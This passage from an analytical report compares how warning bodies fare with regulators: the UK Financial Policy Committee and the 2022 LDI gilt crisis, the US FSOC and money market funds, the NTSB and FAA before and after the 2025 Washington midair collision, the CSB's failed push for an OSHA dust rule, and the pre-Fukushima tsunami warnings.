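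The size of the effect also changed between drafts. *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer* (Edge and Liang 2020, version dated August 2019) reported that countries with the strongest committees were twice as likely to act as those with weaker ones. The final version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang 2022), kept the main conclusions that countries used the buffer more when their committees had tools and votes, and more still when the committee or finance ministry had direct authority. Only 14 countries used the buffer, so the direction of these findings deserves more trust than the percentages.

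Real powers and a small membership probably help, and creating a committee without them probably doesn't. The study doesn't assess whether the countries that acted were right to. It also leaves out borrower limits, which Edge and Liang expected to need even stronger governance. Governments refused the European Systemic Risk Board these limits more often than any other measure.

### The UK committee and the regulators it can direct

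The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the countercyclical buffer itself. It can also direct the country's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgages and on bank borrowing. On other matters, it can make recommendations to the two regulators, which must either act on them or explain why they have not. The committee can make recommendations to anyone else, but they have no duty to reply.

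The committee has seldom needed to give orders. It did so in 2015, when it directed the PRA to limit how much banks could borrow relative to their capital. But in June 2014, before it had any power to direct on mortgages, it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of lenders' new mortgages. Both regulators had put this into effect by October. Their heads sit on the committee and had helped to write the recommendation, which probably matters at least as much as the threat of a direction.

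The Pensions Regulator oversees workplace pension schemes, which were the source of the danger in 2022. It has no seat on the committee, and the committee can't direct it.

### How pension schemes came to threaten the bond market

Many UK employers once promised their workers a pension based on salary. The amount needed today to fund these promises rises when interest rates fall. Pension schemes protect themselves by holding UK government bonds, known as gilts, whose prices also rise when rates fall. Liability-driven investment (LDI) allows a scheme with too little money to borrow so that it can hold gilts and also invest in shares and other assets that might grow faster.

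The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023) gives a simple example. A pension scheme owes £100 and has £90. It puts £50 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £50 and holds £100 of gilts. This protects the scheme against changes in interest rates and leaves it £40 to invest for growth.

This borrowing becomes a problem when interest rates rise quickly. Suppose the yield on long-term gilts (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) rises by one percentage point and their price falls by 20%. The fund now has £80 of gilts and still owes £50, so only £30 of its own money is left. To restore its original ratio of debt to assets, it must collect £10 from the scheme or sell £20 of gilts. If many funds sell at once, they push prices down further and have to sell again.

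### The warning of 2018

In 2017, the Financial Policy Committee asked for a study of borrowing outside the banking system. The resulting assessment, in the Bank of England (2018) *Financial Stability Report*, described the danger well. Institutions that suddenly needed cash might have to sell assets into a falling market. But the report judged that most had enough cash or easily sold assets, and that the risk of forced sales was "currently limited". It called for better monitoring because supervisors lacked the data they needed, and said the Bank would work on this with The Pensions Regulator and others. The assessment was on the agenda when the Governor and the Chancellor met the next month, according to the *Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2018).

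This warning was mild, with no deadline and no proposed limit on borrowing. It was based on a test of whether the pension funds with the largest derivative positions could cope with a rise of one percentage point in gilt yields.

The Pensions Regulator surveyed mainly large pension schemes in 2019 and found that they had arrangements for meeting demands for cash, but it did not then collect the data regularly. The Bank treated the survey as reassuring in its next report. Meanwhile, the pension promises covered by LDI grew from about £1 trillion at the end of 2018 to £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021.

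The survey missed the weakest part of the market. Smaller schemes often used pooled funds, which held only about 15% of LDI assets. Each scheme in a pooled fund could refuse to put in more money, which left the manager no choice but to sell. The Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, later admitted that by looking at the 85%, the authorities had left the other 15% "relatively obscure".

The regulator's job gave it little reason to look harder. Its legal objectives were to protect pensions, the fund that rescues failed schemes, and employers' growth, and it had encouraged schemes to match their assets to their promises. When an adviser to trustees asked about a possible source of instability, the regulator replied that its guidance assumed the Bank would succeed in keeping the financial system stable. John Ralfe, a pensions consultant, told MPs that "everybody thinks somebody else is lying awake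 at night worrying about it."

Some outsiders were worried about LDI funds. The retailer Next warned in 2017 that higher interest rates could force them to sell assets. Con Keating and Iain Clacher, two longstanding critics of LDI, asked in June 2022 whether a major pension fund would fail as rates rose. For their report, the MPs did not look for similar predictions that turned out to be wrong.

### The crisis of 2022 and the response

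On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large unfunded tax cuts. Long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points that day and by another 0.5 the following Monday. On Tuesday they fell at first but ended the day 0.67 points above that morning's level. That evening the Bank of England learned that several liability-driven investment (LDI) funds were likely to run out of money and would have to start winding up the next morning. Wilkins (2024), a member of the Financial Policy Committee, says that yields rose after the government's announcements and that heavily indebted LDI funds then amplified the rise.

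On the Wednesday, the Bank announced that it would buy gilts. It had bought £19.3 billion of them by 14 October and sold them all by January, at a profit of £3.8 billion. The committee had recommended action, and the Bank had the money to take it. Most warning bodies aren't part of an institution that can act on their warnings in this way.

After the crisis, the recommendations became much more specific. In March 2023 the committee said that LDI funds should be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, plus a margin for everyday movements. With a margin of one point, the fund in the earlier example would need roughly £70 of its own money for every £100 of gilts, up from £50. The Pensions Regulator published guidance to this effect within a month. In a formal point-by-point reply to the committee, The Pensions Regulator (2024) said it had built a system to track the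 funds' resilience, added questions on borrowing to its annual survey of schemes, and doubled its number of investment consultants.

The committee still had no power to direct the regulator, but this time it got almost everything it asked for. A crisis had occurred since its earlier request, and the new request specified a number. The recommendation doesn't deserve all the credit, though. By November 2022 the Irish and Luxembourg regulators, who oversee most pooled funds, had already reported that the funds could withstand a rise in yields of three to four percentage points. The committee's minimum mostly preserved the protection that fund managers had already built up out of fear. That was still useful, because holding so much spare capital is expensive and the fear was bound to fade.

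The MPs called the work of 2018 and 2019 a "missed opportunity", and more should certainly have followed from it. But a power of direction might not have prevented the crisis, because the committee could only have ordered what it thought necessary, and in 2018 it thought the risk was limited. Better data on the pooled funds would have helped more. A right to demand those data, or a seat on the committee for The Pensions Regulator, might have been more useful than a right to give orders.

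The resilience has lasted so far. Mondaq's *UK Pensions What's New This Week* (2025) reports that a review by The Pensions Regulator found larger buffers, quicker ways of raising cash and much smaller LDI holdings. In January 2025 the Bank opened a facility that can lend to pension schemes and LDI funds when the gilt market is in trouble.

Changing the regulator's mandate has proved harder. In 2023 the committee recommended that The Pensions Regulator be given a remit to consider financial stability. The government accepted this in principle, and the regulator says it now considers financial stability. But the list of its legal objectives in Actuarial Post's *TPR welcomes proposals to boost scale and value in pensions* still doesn't mention it. According to LCP's *Pensions Bulletin 2026/19* (2026), a bill announced in May 2026 is likely to give the regulator a duty to support economic growth.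 That duty may conflict with attention to financial stability.

The Financial Policy Committee still has its own powers, but it too has been loosening some requirements. In December 2025 it kept the countercyclical buffer at 2% and lowered its benchmark for the total capital banks need from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets.

### The US Council and money market funds

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has less power to act. Congress created it in 2010, with the Treasury Secretary as chair and the heads of the main financial regulators among its ten voting members. Ten is far too many by the standards of Edge and Liang's study. The Federal Reserve Board, not the council, sets the countercyclical buffer, and the United States was not among the 14 countries that had used it by 2019.

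The Council can recommend that a regulator adopt stricter rules, and the regulator then has 90 days to act or explain. As Edge and Liang point out, the Council can also designate a nonbank financial company as systemically important, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Descriptions of the Council often leave out this second power.

The Council's first big test was money market funds. These funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and for decades they let investors withdraw at a fixed price of $1 a share. The fixed price encourages runs. If a fund has 100 shares but only $99 in assets, investors who cash in the first 50 shares get $50, leaving $49 for the other 50. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent to the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, could no longer pay $1 a share. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar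 funds until the Treasury guaranteed them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, tightened their rules in 2010. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to go further but gave up in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners were opposed. The Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, then urged the Council to step in. He also raised the possibility of designating funds or their managers, which the industry badly wanted to avoid.

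In November 2012 the Council published three options for comment. The first was to let share prices move with the value of the assets. The second was to keep the $1 price, with a capital cushion of up to 1% and a 30-day delay on withdrawing the last 3% of a large investor's money. The third was a 3% cushion combined with other safeguards.

The Council never turned this draft into a final recommendation, so the 90-day deadline never started. The SEC issued its own proposals in June 2013 and adopted rules in July 2014 by three votes to two. Institutional funds that lent to companies or local governments had to let their share prices move. All funds except those holding government debt could charge investors for withdrawing money, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, if their most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total.

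The Council's pressure probably helped, because the SEC had been stuck only months before it moved. But the SEC also had a new chair, and its economists had answered the sceptical commissioners' questions. Its rules only partly followed the Council's suggestions. The SEC adopted moving prices, one of the Council's three options, but left out the capital cushions and added fees and a halt on withdrawals, which were not among those options.

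The rules led investors to move about $1 trillion into funds that hold government debt before the rules took full effect in 2016, so much less money was exposed to a run. But the remaining funds were still not safe. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about 30% of the assets in publicly offered institutional funds that lent to companies in two weeks, and the Federal Reserve had to support the market. Moving prices did not stop the run. The rules' 30% threshold seems to have made it worse, because investors wanted to get out before a fund could charge them or lock them in.

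The SEC removed the link to that threshold in July 2023, again by three votes to two. It also ended the funds' power to halt withdrawals under the 2014 rules, made all funds hold more assets they could sell quickly, and required institutional funds to charge departing investors on days of heavy withdrawals. These changes came 15 years after the first run and more than ten years after the Council's draft.

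At the start of 2026 the Council still had its legal power to designate companies, but no company was designated. It had designated four between 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the Council had ignored the cost to the company, and the Council released the other three by the end of 2018. In 2019 it made designation a last resort. It reversed that policy in 2023 but made no new designations. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Council would put more emphasis on economic growth and on removing burdensome rules.

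## US accident investigators and the agencies they advise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes many recommendations a year, and like those of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, they require a response within 90 days. The NTSB can't make rules for airlines or railways, but the Department of Transportation must answer every recommendation it receives from the board. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has a similar right to an answer.

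People who want an investigator for AI accidents often name the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as their model. The NTSB has a good overall record of getting its recommendations adopted, but it does much worse when it asks for expensive rules. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked for one such rule for 11 years, and then the workplace regulator, OSHA, abandoned it.

### How an NTSB recommendation works

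The NTSB can make a recommendation at any point in an investigation. It writes to whoever can best fix the problem, which may be a regulator, an aircraft maker, an airline or a union. Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 90 days to reply in writing. The department must say whether it will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must give a timetable if it agrees or reasons if it refuses. Manufacturers, airlines and the armed forces have no such duty.

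After the first reply, the two sides may keep writing for years. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) covers all 187 aviation recommendations the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019 and reports between two and several dozen letters for each. NTSB staff assess the replies, the Board's members approve a status, and the public can look up the letters and the status in an online database. The table shows the main statuses, as the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines them, with Roggow's count for each at the end of January 2025.

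| Status | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked, or something that meets the same goal | 55 |
| Open, unacceptable | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly | 14 |
| Closed, acceptable | The recipient has done it, or something as good or better | 80 |
| Closed, unacceptable | The recipient has refused or taken too long, and the NTSB has stopped asking | 29 |
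| Closed, reconsidered | The NTSB accepts the recipient's reasons, or the recipient had already acted | 4 |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have removed the need | 5 |

The "reconsidered" status lets the NTSB admit that a recommendation was wrong. The NTSB used it only four times, usually because the recipient had fixed the problem a few weeks before the recommendation came out. So the NTSB almost never told recipients that they had been right to refuse.

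From 1990 to 2023 the NTSB also campaigned through a Most Wanted List of unsolved safety problems, some of which stayed on it for years. It has since replaced the list with a monthly web page about recommendations that recipients have carried out. The page gives those recipients good publicity but puts little pressure on others.

### How often recipients do what the NTSB asks

The NTSB's acceptance rate of just over 80% goes back decades. Roggow cites a 1995 article by Sweedler, a former NTSB official, who found a similar rate for the nearly 9,000 recommendations issued since 1967. The latest annual figure is higher, at 88%. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page.

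A rate based on closed cases leaves out the ones still open, and aviation has many of those. At least five years after the NTSB issued the 187 recommendations in Roggow's study, recipients had carried out 80 (43%), and another 69 were still open. If recipients complete every plan that the NTSB considers acceptable, the share carried out will reach 72%.

Even successful recommendations take a long time. When Roggow sorted the 118 closed cases by duration, the middle third had taken between 2.6 and 4.8 years, and the slowest third up to 7.8 years. These figures understate the delay because they leave out the 69 unfinished cases.

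The FAA can act much faster when it chooses to. In 2018 the NTSB urgently asked it to ban commercial open-door flights on which passengers wore harnesses they could not release quickly. The FAA issued the ban three days later. The NTSB took another four months to close the file, so some of the measured delay is paperwork.

The FAA receives most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations, and its record is weaker than the headline rate. *Up in the Air*, a news investigation by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, counted 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000. The NTSB had marked nearly a quarter as closed with unacceptable action or as superseded by a later recommendation. Of the 187 still open (coincidentally the same number as in Roggow's study), about a third had an unacceptable response.

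The figure of a quarter probably overstates how often the FAA refused. The NTSB marks a recommendation as superseded when a newer one addresses the same issue, sometimes even when the FAA's response was acceptable. But the total also includes open recommendations, some of which the FAA will presumably refuse.

One long dispute concerns small commercial operators, such as charter companies and air taxis. After a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2016 to require flight data recorders and monitoring on their aircraft. It has since repeated the request five times. Featherston and colleagues found that the later accidents behind these repeated requests killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others in a 2020 helicopter crash. A recorder would not necessarily have saved them, though. Its main use is to help a company notice dangerous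 flying before it leads to an accident.

But repetition sometimes works. The NTSB also wanted these operators to have safety management systems, formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. It repeated that request seven times, and the FAA adopted a rule in 2024.

### The FAA's reasons for refusing

The FAA told Featherston and colleagues that it agrees with "the vast majority" of the NTSB's recommendations. Disagreements over the rest often involve cost. The journalists read the letters on recommendations where the NTSB had found the FAA's response unacceptable. At least 29 sets of letters mentioned cost-benefit analysis, and 90 contained the word "cost".

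The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would make transport safer, but the FAA has to justify the expense. A 1993 presidential order requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant new rules, with a fuller analysis for those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The White House budget office reviews the result. The FAA must also publish a draft and consider public comments, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told journalists that the agency wants to act on the recommendations but that "sometimes those protections slow you down."

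Measures against rare disasters have trouble passing this kind of test. Suppose a crash kills 67 people and the FAA values each life at $13 million, close to the figure its department has used in recent years. The loss of life is valued at about $870 million. If such a crash happens once every 20 years and a new rule would halve the risk, the rule saves an average of about $22 million a year. It fails the test if airlines and aircraft owners would have to spend more than that. If the crash would otherwise happen every five years, the same rule saves about $87 million a year.

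There are good reasons to have the test. Money that airlines spend on a device that saves very few lives could save more lives elsewhere, and the NTSB doesn't have to make that comparison. But the answer depends heavily on how often the accident will happen. For a type of accident that hasn't happened recently, near misses are usually the best evidence. The FAA had a great many of these around Washington and did not use them properly.

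### What people knew before the Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a published path called Route 4. The two aircraft collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board.

Route 4 passed underneath the approach to runway 33. The NTSB (2025) calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter strayed from the shoreline or the aircraft came in low. The helicopter in this accident was flying above the limit, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

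Controllers kept helicopters and jets apart mainly by asking the helicopter pilots to look out for the jets, a practice called visual separation. That night, the helicopter's crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the crew did not know a collision was coming. One Army instructor admitted to investigators that he sometimes reported seeing traffic before he had found it, if he knew it was far away.

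Helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flights (Michigan Public, 2025). That is about 390 times a month. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots also filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters through one voluntary reporting scheme alone.

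Many of those 15,214 events were probably harmless, because a pilot who can see the other aircraft can safely pass within a mile of it. Years of close passes without a crash may even have persuaded people that visual separation worked. But an agency looking for collision risk would have wanted to know where the closest passes were happening, and a map would have shown a cluster around the crash site.

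An FAA computer system that automatically flagged risky events produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed each report by hand, mostly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. The airline had no access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other, and the Army never asked the FAA for its data. The Army also had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flights, so it didn't know that they often flew above the maximum height. In 2021, GAO called on the FAA to set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators around Washington, but the airport still had no formal process for this when the crash happened.

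The controllers in the airport's tower understood the danger best. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section by the airport. In later years they again suggested moving it. Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not acted. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its rules reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

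The FAA's rules also required an annual review of every helicopter route, but the agency could not show the NTSB any record of reviewing these routes.

These failures had little to do with cost-benefit tests, because moving a helicopter route or printing a warning on a chart costs far less than fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft. The controllers' problem was that they had no right to an answer. The NTSB had that right, but it made recommendations about Route 4 only after the crash.

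False alarms also played a part on the night of the crash. The tower had a system that alerted controllers when two aircraft were getting too close, and it could be heard behind 18 of the controller's radio messages in the half hour before the crash. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and the system showed every alert the same way, however serious. The controller responded to the real alert after about six seconds.

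### The missing cockpit displays

The NTSB had warned about a more general problem long before the crash. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position, using a technology called ADS-B Out. They do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and can show pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB has wanted the FAA to require ADS-B In since 2008.

The jet had an older warning system, which announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision without giving the other aircraft's position. The system can also give instructions to climb or descend, but its designers had switched off that function below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near the ground. In an NTSB simulation of a system using ADS-B In, the jet's pilots got their first warning 59 seconds before the collision, and it included the helicopter's direction, distance and height.

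Two months before the crash, the FAA turned down a narrower request. After two air-tour planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked for ADS-B In on air tours in busy areas and later pressed the FAA about other small commercial passenger flights. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them "at this time."

Agreeing to the request would not have put a display in either the airliner or the Army helicopter that collided near Washington, however bad this letter looks in hindsight. The FAA's failure to adopt the NTSB's broader position is more relevant. Even then, these systems work best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, and the helicopter wasn't doing so. Its pilots had tablets that could show traffic, but they were probably too busy flying low at night to look at them.

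### The response to the crash

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations asking the FAA to close the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from the same strip in the opposite direction, and to find helicopters another route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy agreed the same day. He admitted that "the data was there" and that nobody had analysed it effectively, according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025). Three days later the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing that part of the route at all times. The NTSB recorded its first recommendation as "exceeded".

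It is unclear how much the NTSB contributed to this. The FAA had already restricted flights around the airport immediately after the crash, and it would probably have been reluctant to reopen the route even without the NTSB's recommendation. But the recommendation may have helped make a temporary closure permanent.

The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 and made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach as the first cause. Other causes include the FAA's failure to review the route and to act on recommendations about the risk of a collision. The contributing factors include the FAA's failure to carry out the NTSB's earlier advice on ADS-B In. The NTSB has an interest in drawing attention to its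 own ignored advice, but its evidence about the helicopter route came largely from the FAA's data and staff.

By the time of the investigation, the FAA had changed its position on ADS-B In. A senior FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the agency now supported requiring it wherever aircraft must broadcast their position. Congress could spare the FAA much of the argument about costs by ordering it to make the rule, and both chambers set out to pass such an order.

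The ROTOR Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in December 2025, would have required ADS-B In everywhere the NTSB wanted it. In February 2026 the NTSB reviewed the House's alternative, the ALERT Act, line by line and found that it would fully carry out only seven of the new recommendations. For many others, the bill substituted a study, a working group or a committee for the measure itself. On ADS-B In, it required most aircraft only to have equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, and only in some airspace. The House passed a version of its bill in April.

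The two chambers of Congress agreed in principle on ADS-B In on 17 November 2026 but were still arguing about military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a final deal on 7 December. It would require aircraft that must broadcast their position to also have working ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and it would stop the military from switching off its broadcasts on routine flights (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Both chambers still have to vote on the deal, and the president has to sign it.

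If the bill becomes law, the NTSB will get what it wanted 23 years after first taking this position. Most of that delay came before the crash, which killed 67 people. Within about 15 months of the crash, the FAA and both chambers of Congress had accepted some version of the idea, though they needed longer to agree on the details.

### The Chemical Safety Board and combustible dust

Congress created the CSB in 1990 and partly modelled it on the NTSB. Under the Clean Air Act, the Secretary of Labor has 180 days to answer the CSB's recommendations, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB's. The answer must state whether the department will make a rule and give reasons if it won't. This duty covers the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator.

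Many ordinary materials, including sugar, flour, wood, plastic and some metals, can explode when ground into fine dust. A small explosion inside a machine shakes loose the dust that has settled on beams and ledges. This dust fills the air and catches fire, causing a second explosion that is often much bigger than the first. Companies can prevent most of the damage by containing the dust and cleaning up what escapes.

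In 2003 dust explosions killed 14 workers at three factories, which made rubber products for medical use, car insulation and aluminium wheels. The CSB investigated all three and then looked for a pattern. Its study, published in November 2006, found 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 people and injured 718. Fire-safety experts had already written voluntary standards that would have prevented many of these accidents. The CSB asked OSHA to turn the main parts of those standards into a binding rule for general industry.

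OSHA had good evidence that such a rule could work. After grain elevator explosions killed dozens of people in a single month in 1977, it issued a rule for grain handling in 1987. Grain explosions later became less frequent and less deadly.

This time OSHA chose targeted inspections, which it began in October 2007. Four months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. The CSB found that the company had let large amounts of sugar dust build up around the plant, even though people in the industry had known about the danger for decades.

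OSHA's leaders argued that their inspectors could already punish such neglect under existing rules, such as those on housekeeping. OSHA did propose fines of nearly $9 million against Imperial Sugar under those rules, but only after the explosion, and inspectors can visit only a small share of workplaces. A specific rule would also have given instructions to companies that did not understand the danger.

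The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2008 to force OSHA to make a dust rule, but the Senate never did. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009, under a new administration, and asked the public for information. It then repeatedly postponed the next step, a consultation with small businesses. In 2013 the CSB declared OSHA's response unacceptable and put a dust rule at the top of its own new list of most-wanted improvements. In 2017 corn dust exploded at a mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, and killed five workers. Less than two months later, in July, OSHA dropped the rule from its agenda, citing limited resources and other priorities.

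Delays like this are normal at OSHA. GAO found in 2012 that the safety and health standards OSHA had issued since 1981 took more than seven years on average, and one took 19 years. OSHA has to show that a rule addresses a significant risk and that the affected industries can afford it, and defend its evidence in court. For dust, this meant studying many industries with different materials, machines and profits.

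### Why similar duties gave different results

The two investigators have similar rights to a reply, so those rights can't explain why one usually succeeds and the other failed on its most important request. Recipients can also act without a legal duty to reply. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the NTSB made three recommendations to De Havilland Canada, a private foreign company that did not have to reply. The company revised its maintenance manual and warned owners about unapproved parts, and the NTSB closed all three recommendations as satisfactory in April 2026.

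The type of request seems to matter more. Changing a manual takes little effort and needs nobody else's permission, while a new rule for a whole industry can take a regulator years. Roggow's data fit this explanation. Of the 43 recommendations that the NTSB marked unacceptable, whether open or closed, 29 dealt with company, management, staffing or regulatory issues. Of the 80 that recipients had carried out, 37 did. Roggow did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the category is broad.

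On this view, comparing the NTSB's overall record with the CSB's failure on dust is misleading. The closest match in aviation to a dust rule is a requirement for ADS-B In, which would also impose costs on thousands of owners, many of them small. The NTSB had been pressing for ADS-B In even longer than the CSB pressed for a dust rule, with no more success until the Washington crash.

The structure of the industry makes these requests easier or harder. The FAA certifies every airliner and already deals closely with the few companies that make and fly most of them. OSHA oversees millions of workplaces, and many of those with dangerous dust are small businesses that rarely see an inspector. The grain rule supports this explanation, because OSHA was able to regulate dust when it had to study only one industry, though even that rule took ten years and came only after a month of severe explosions.

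Public attention probably explains much of what happened after the disasters. The Washington crash killed airline passengers at an airport that members of Congress use regularly, and the victims' families kept campaigning for almost two years. The Imperial Sugar explosion held Congress's attention only for a while. Dust explosions usually kill a few workers at a time, in towns that most politicians never visit. Without a law from Congress, OSHA was free to prioritize other work.

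Expense can't be the whole explanation, because before the crash the FAA had also refused the controllers' cheap requests about Route 4. The FAA closed the route permanently within three days of the NTSB's recommendation, and by far the biggest change in between was that 67 people had died. Regulators are more likely to act after an accident, which helps an investigator that mostly studies past accidents, but its recommendations tend to come too late for the first victims.

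The CSB is also much smaller, with about a tenth of the NTSB's budget. With more money, it could have investigated more explosions and campaigned harder, but that probably wouldn't have produced a dust rule. The CSB had already made a strong case, and OSHA had accepted enough of it to start work, but the CSB had no way to keep OSHA working when OSHA's priorities changed.

A small investigator is also easier to abolish. In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed ending the CSB's funding and closing the agency by the end of September 2026. Congress makes that decision, and it kept funding the CSB when Trump's first administration tried to abolish it.

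## The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

In July 2002, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee warned that an earthquake causing a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's northeastern coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on that coast. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. By then TEPCO had known for almost three years that the kind of earthquake the committee had warned about could flood the site, but it had not built a seawall.

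### The 2002 assessment

The committee belongs to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. Parliament created the headquarters in 1995, after the Kobe earthquake, partly because research findings were not reaching disaster planners.

The committee was concerned about tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips unusually slowly, so people feel little shaking but the wave is large. It counted three along the trench in about 400 years (1611, 1677 and 1896), the last of which killed about 22,000 people. None had started off the coast of Fukushima, but the trench has a similar structure along its length, so the committee saw no reason to think the next one would start where the others had.

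The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002) based its probabilities on three earthquakes in 400 years, or one every 133 years. If they happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − *e*^(−30/133), or about 20%. Each earthquake breaks about 200 km of an 800 km zone, so the committee estimated one earthquake every 530 years for any particular 200 km stretch, and a 30-year chance of about 6%.

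A cover note cautioned disaster planners that records of past earthquakes were limited and that the figures contained errors. In March 2003, the committee added confidence grades from A (high) to D (low). The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *プレートの沈み込みに伴う大地震に関する長期評価の信頼度について* gives an A for confidence in the expected earthquake's size, but only a C ("somewhat low") for both its location and probability.

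### What the regulator asked for, and what TEPCO did

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated nuclear plants, reacted quickly. In August 2002 it told TEPCO that a simulation of possible tsunami damage was needed, according to an official's testimony reported in Kyodo News' *Gov’t scrapped proposed Fukushima tsunami simulation 9 yrs before crisis* (2018). TEPCO replied that there was no historical record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima and that such earthquakes happened only in special places.

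NISA then asked TEPCO to find out what the committee's view was based on. TEPCO consulted one expert from the subcommittee that had drafted the assessment. He told the company that he had objected, but that the subcommittee had concluded such earthquakes could happen anywhere. TEPCO passed this on to NISA and said it would treat the matter as a question of probability. NISA accepted this before the end of the month, and nobody ran the simulation.

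TEPCO could also cite a rival standard, a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002 for estimating the tsunami height to plan for at a nuclear plant. Engineers took the past tsunami that had affected the site most, modelled the earthquake behind it, and varied the model's details to allow for error. The method included no tsunami earthquake off Fukushima because none was on record there. The group that wrote it included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies.

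In September 2006 the government's Nuclear Safety Commission issued a new guide that required plants to withstand even an "extremely rare" tsunami that might occur while they were operating. NISA told power companies to check their existing plants against it. TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 left tsunamis for the final report, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

Around April 2008, TEPCO received the results of a tsunami simulation by an affiliated company. The simulation placed the 1896 earthquake in the part of the trench off Fukushima and calculated the wave using the engineers' own method. In the simulation, the water reached 15.7 metres above sea level at the southeastern edge of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres, and was up to 2.6 metres deep around Unit 4. When the plant was licensed, its designers had assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres.

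TEPCO studied possible defences, decided not to build any for the time being, and instead asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the committee's assessment. Later that year, TEPCO made a separate calculation for a great tsunami in 869, whose traces geologists were finding along the coast. It ran the plant for almost three years without reporting the 15.7-metre estimate to NISA.

In March 2011, four and a half years after NISA's instruction, TEPCO still had not submitted its final safety report. It had not settled whether to assume a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so it had not decided on a seawall or on protecting the emergency generators. On 7 March, four days before the tsunami, NISA officials discussed newer tsunami estimates with TEPCO for 30 or 40 minutes.

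### Why the warning did not bind anyone

The assessment gave a warning but recommended no action. The education and science ministry's summary of the headquarters' tasks (MEXT, 2017) includes planning, surveys, evaluation and publicity, but no power to make a regulator respond. If NISA had been required to respond, it would have had to defend TEPCO's argument to the seismologists who had already considered and rejected it. Instead, NISA heard the seismologists' case only through TEPCO.

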